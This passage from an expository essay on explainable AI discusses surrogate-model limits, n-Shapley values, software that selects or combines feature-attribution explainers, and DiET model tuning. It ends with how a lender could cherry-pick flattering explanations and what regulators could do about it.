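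Dependence between features can hide an error in another way. Suppose 45% of real applicants have both a guarantor and a home, 45% have neither, 5% have only a guarantor, and 5% have only a home. If the neighbourhood has the same proportions, the best additive weights are still 3 and 3, but the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.36. The surrogate looks better only because the people it describes badly are rare. For someone with just one of the two, the surrogate predicts 2.8, while the model's output is 1. The report in step 6 should therefore include the largest error as well as the average.

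### Raising the order of Shapley values

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) offers a ready-made way to enlarge the surrogate class. Its n-Shapley values assign a number to every group of up to n features. At n = 1 they are ordinary SHAP values, and at n = 2 they are the interaction values that Lundberg's team uses for trees.

With "neither" as the reference, order 1 gives our applicant 3 for the guarantor and 3 for the home, because Shapley values split the four joint points evenly. Order 2 gives 1 for the guarantor, 1 for the home and 4 for the two together. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that order n recovers any model that is a sum of effects involving at most n features each. Their proof also covers correlated features if the explainer fills in absent features independently of the known ones, as interventional TreeSHAP does.

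An adaptive explainer could raise n until the error is low enough. The two authors don't build one, but they measure how much interaction there is in additive models, boosted trees, random forests and k-nearest-neighbour classifiers across four datasets. Models with interactions were usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets, but the additive models did fairly well.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, tended to be less accurate than the additive model but had very strong interactions. A lender could explain it easily by showing the applicant those past cases. For a model like this, step 5 should be to switch to a different kind of explanation rather than keep adding interactions.

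Estimation is another limit. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate every subset of the features, which means 1,024 subsets for ten features, each averaged over a sample of data. They tested the estimates on checkerboard patterns, whose only effect is one interaction among k features. With up to a million samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could detect a seven-way one without estimating it precisely. With too few samples, the estimates also contained smaller effects that weren't in the function. The probes in step 2 can therefore find interactions that don't exist, and only the test on fresh inputs would expose them.

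Bordt and von Luxburg argue that Shapley values don't perform local function approximation, because the values don't depend on the model's behaviour close to the input. Han et al. classify KernelSHAP as local function approximation because it fits a surrogate to the model's outputs on inputs with features switched off. They agree on what SHAP computes and disagree mostly about whether such distant inputs count as a neighbourhood.

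### Software that chooses an explainer

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) introduced AutoXAI, a program that recommends an explainer for tabular data. The user says what she wants to know and how much she values each of several properties. AutoXAI drops the explainers that don't suit that kind of question, tries different settings for the others and ranks them by a weighted score.

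The main test compared LIME and KernelSHAP for an imaginary doctor who wants explanations of a small neural network's diabetes predictions. The doctor weighted stability at 1, low infidelity at 2 and brevity at 0.5. On a dataset of 442 patients and ten features, LIME came first with a score of 1.023, while the best version of SHAP scored −0.287. On a second diabetes dataset, LIME beat SHAP by only 1.412 to 1.282.

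In both cases, the winning explanation named a single feature. That result depends heavily on the weight given to brevity. The first column of scores below is from the paper, and the other two use the paper's published component scores with a lower weight on brevity.

| LIME explanation | Brevity 0.5 | Brevity 0.4 | Brevity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1.023 | 0.978 | 0.888 |
| Three features | 1.019 | 0.994 | 0.945 |
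| Five features | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.949 |

Each column has a different winner. Few doctors could say whether brevity should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.4, so Cugny and colleagues sensibly advise users to look at explanations of several lengths.

AutoXAI also saves computing time by stopping a measurement once the result settles and by reusing earlier calculations. Together, these shortcuts cut the time to measure LIME's stability from 488 seconds to 1.2 and changed the score by about 4%.

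Two later programs choose from more explainers. One of them, *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), detects a network's architecture and uses a table to find the explainers that can run on it. It then tunes each explainer's settings using a fidelity metric. For a network that finds tumours in liver scans, the program recommended 14 explainers. After tuning, the heatmaps from LIME and KernelSHAP overlapped much better with the liver, mainly because the new settings divided the image into better patches.

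PnPXAI's table lists LIME and KernelSHAP for every architecture and data type. This is correct, since both need only inputs and outputs, but an explainer that can run on a model may still make assumptions that don't fit it. You can't tell from the architecture alone whether the trained network is nearly linear or full of interactions.

*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) chooses among 11 explainers for language models that match social media posts with fact-checked claims. It scores each explainer on faithfulness and plausibility, using 512 pairs of texts in which people marked the relevant words.

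Occlusion came first with an average score of 0.819, just ahead of gradient SHAP (0.797) and saliency (0.794), a form of plain gradients. It won because its explanations best matched the annotators' judgments, with a plausibility of 0.675 against 0.627 and 0.621. On faithfulness alone, it scored very slightly below the other two (0.963 against 0.967 and 0.966). In a separate comparison of three search strategies, all of them selected saliency. o-MEGA allows users to give plausibility no weight, which is the better setting for people who want to know what the model relies on.

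These programs automate parts of steps 2 to 5, but they never enlarge the surrogate class or withhold an explanation. The 2026 survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* still lists how to choose an explainer among the field's open practical questions.

### Combining several explanations

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) take a weighted average of several explainers instead of choosing one. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem as one of their reasons. For each prediction, their method sets non-negative weights that add up to 1.

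A combination of explainers can be more accurate than any of them alone when their errors cancel. For a linear model with weights of 3 and −2, explainers that return (4, −2) and (2, −2) each have a squared error of 1, but their average is exactly right. If they had returned (4, −2) and (5, −2), no average could have been more accurate than the first one alone. Decker and colleagues prove that, for metrics like squared error, the combination's error equals the weighted average of the individual errors minus a term for how much the explanations differ.

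Finding the best weights is a standard optimisation problem with a single minimum, so it is quick to solve. The team estimated the weights from 50 altered versions of each image and tested the result on 200 new ones. The table shows infidelity, where lower is better, for five image networks and seven explainers.

| Network | Best single explainer | Plain average | Optimised combination |
|---|---|---|---|
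| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT, a transformer | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin, a transformer | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The optimised combination reduced infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single explainer, while a plain average never beat it.

The best weights varied widely between networks and between images. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single explainer works for every prediction. Some of the variation may arise because 50 samples give noisy estimates, and because shifting weight between explainers that return similar results makes little difference. A second experiment is more convincing. The team combined six versions of LIME, and the versions that highlight only a few patches got more weight on images with small objects than on images with large ones.

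Combining attributions doesn't enlarge the surrogate class, because an average of attributions still gives one number to each feature. For the guarantor model, no mixture of additive explanations can bring the mean squared error below 1. The method can correct for differences in noise and settings, but Decker and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove a weakness all the explainers share.

### Changing the model instead

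Another way to reduce the mismatch is to adjust the model until a simple explainer works on it, as Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) do in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*. Their explainer searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output when a plain colour covers the rest. This can fail on an ordinary network because covering even an irrelevant part can make the image look strange enough to change the output.

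Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning or DiET, starts with a copy of the original network and alternates between two steps:

1. For each training image, find a small set of pixels that keeps the output nearly the same.
2. Retrain the copy so that its output for the covered image matches its output for the full one, and so that both stay close to the original network's output.

The set of pixels shrinks each round. The team tested DiET on handwritten digits with distracting backgrounds and on chest X-rays with a faint patch of noise planted in every healthy image. When the team moved the patch to the images with pneumonia, the original X-ray network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The network relied entirely on the patch, so a good explanation had to highlight it.

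On the X-rays, the overlap between the explanation and the correct pixels was 0.821 for DiET and 0.528 for the next-best method, where 1 is perfect. On the digits, it was 0.461 and 0.389. Across three datasets, the adjusted networks gave the same label as the originals for 99.5% to 100% of images.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that models that make the same prediction often rely on different features, so the two networks may do so even if they agree on most labels. If a lender uses its original model to refuse an applicant, an explanation of the adjusted model may not describe the refusal. The lender can avoid this problem by using the adjusted model for its decisions too, but it then has to check that the new model is just as accurate and fair. DiET also requires the training data and full access to the original model, so outside auditors can't use it.

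### The theorem applied to the selector

A program that chooses among explainers is itself an explainer, because it takes a model and an input and returns a surrogate. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies to it too. Here G contains every surrogate that any of the candidate explainers could return, and whichever surrogate the program picks still has a neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

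Whether the selector lowers this minimum depends on its candidates. For the guarantor model, every additive surrogate is off by at least 1 point on some combination, so d is 1 for squared error. A selector that chooses among LIME, SHAP and occlusion leaves d at 1, since all three return additive surrogates. Adding a candidate with an interaction term lowers d to zero.

As before, the failure does the user no harm if it lies outside the neighbourhood that her question fixes in advance.

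Wolpert's result about cross-validation doesn't directly apply to steps 4 and 5, which choose a surrogate by its performance on held-back inputs. His theorem concerns cases whose true answers the learner can't look up, whereas an explainer with access to the model can measure the error in a neighbourhood by running the model on as many fresh inputs from it as the available compute allows. This sampling can still miss a narrow spike, and it doesn't determine which neighbourhood matters to the user.

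### Tests that favour one explainer

Choosing an explainer by a perturbation test can be circular. Each test favours explainers that alter the features the same way the test does, as in the experiments by Han and colleagues, so the choice of test largely determines which explainer scores best.

AutoXAI's evaluation may put SHAP at a disadvantage. It measures infidelity by adding noise to the features, and this kind of test penalises exact contributions, which SHAP returns. Cugny and colleagues suggest that SHAP did worse because the neural network made little use of relationships between features, but the choice of test could explain the result just as well.

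The circularity is harmless if the question determines the test. When an applicant asks about losing her guarantor, an explainer that removes features should score best on a test that removes features. The circularity becomes a problem when someone chooses a test because it is standard or easy to run, then treats the explainer with the highest score as the best for every purpose.

Testing the winning explainer on other kinds of change shows how widely its advantage holds. Decker's team set the weights of their combined explainer using blurred pixels, then tested it on ResNet-18 with black pixels and with average-coloured ones. It still had the lowest infidelity, at 2.82 and 2.78, against 3.14 and 3.10 for the best single explainers. The advantage didn't extend to ROAD, a test that fills in removed pixels more naturally. When ROAD removed 10% of the pixels, the combination tuned for faithfulness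 did worse than guided backpropagation alone. The combination tuned for stability did best.

### More terms to read

Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a surrogate that included every interaction would be almost as hard to read as the model. An adaptive explainer can keep the surrogate simpler by adding terms one at a time, starting with the one that reduces the error most, and stopping at the agreed limit.

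The explainer can also narrow the question instead of enlarging the surrogate. If our applicant has no plans to sell her home, she only needs to know how the guarantor affects the model's output for a homeowner. On that neighbourhood the model is 1 + 5x₁, so the guarantor's effect is exactly 5. The explanation should state that this holds only while she owns the home.

Setting the limit on complexity requires knowing how people use such explanations, and there is little evidence on that. Kim and colleagues surveyed 31 machine-learning researchers and developers, who rated PnPXAI's recommendations at 4.13 on average, apparently out of 5, but their satisfaction doesn't show that they understood the explanations correctly.

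### Flattering explanations

Adaptive design gives the provider of an explanation a lot of freedom. A lender that wants to avoid drawing attention to income could try several references, neighbourhoods and weights, then send the applicant whichever result ranks income last. In the original loan model, changing SHAP's reference from zeros to a typical applicant was enough to put income last.

Reporting the error doesn't fully solve the problem. Both formulas for the guarantor model have zero error, but a lender could use the first to stress the interaction and the second to play it down. A provider can also tamper with the model itself. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* cites work on building models whose explanations always look harmless. Bhalla and colleagues trained networks whose gradients pointed to an irrelevant corner of every image, with no loss of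 accuracy. Gradient-based explanations of these networks became much worse, while DiET's changed relatively little.

The best protection is to take the choice away from the provider. A regulator or an industry body could fix the questions, references, surrogate classes and error limit before anyone sees an explanation, and require lenders to publish every surrogate they tried. An auditor with access to the model could then rerun the procedure and check the reported error, but outsiders without access have to trust the lender's figures. Certified regions would also help, because they show where an explanation holds.

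Declining to explain can also be abused, since a lender could set a very strict limit and then claim that no surrogate meets it. A lender with a duty to give reasons shouldn't have the option to decline. If its model has no readable explanation for the questions that applicants ask, the lender can switch to a simpler model, and the results of Bordt and von Luxburg suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly on many tabular datasets.
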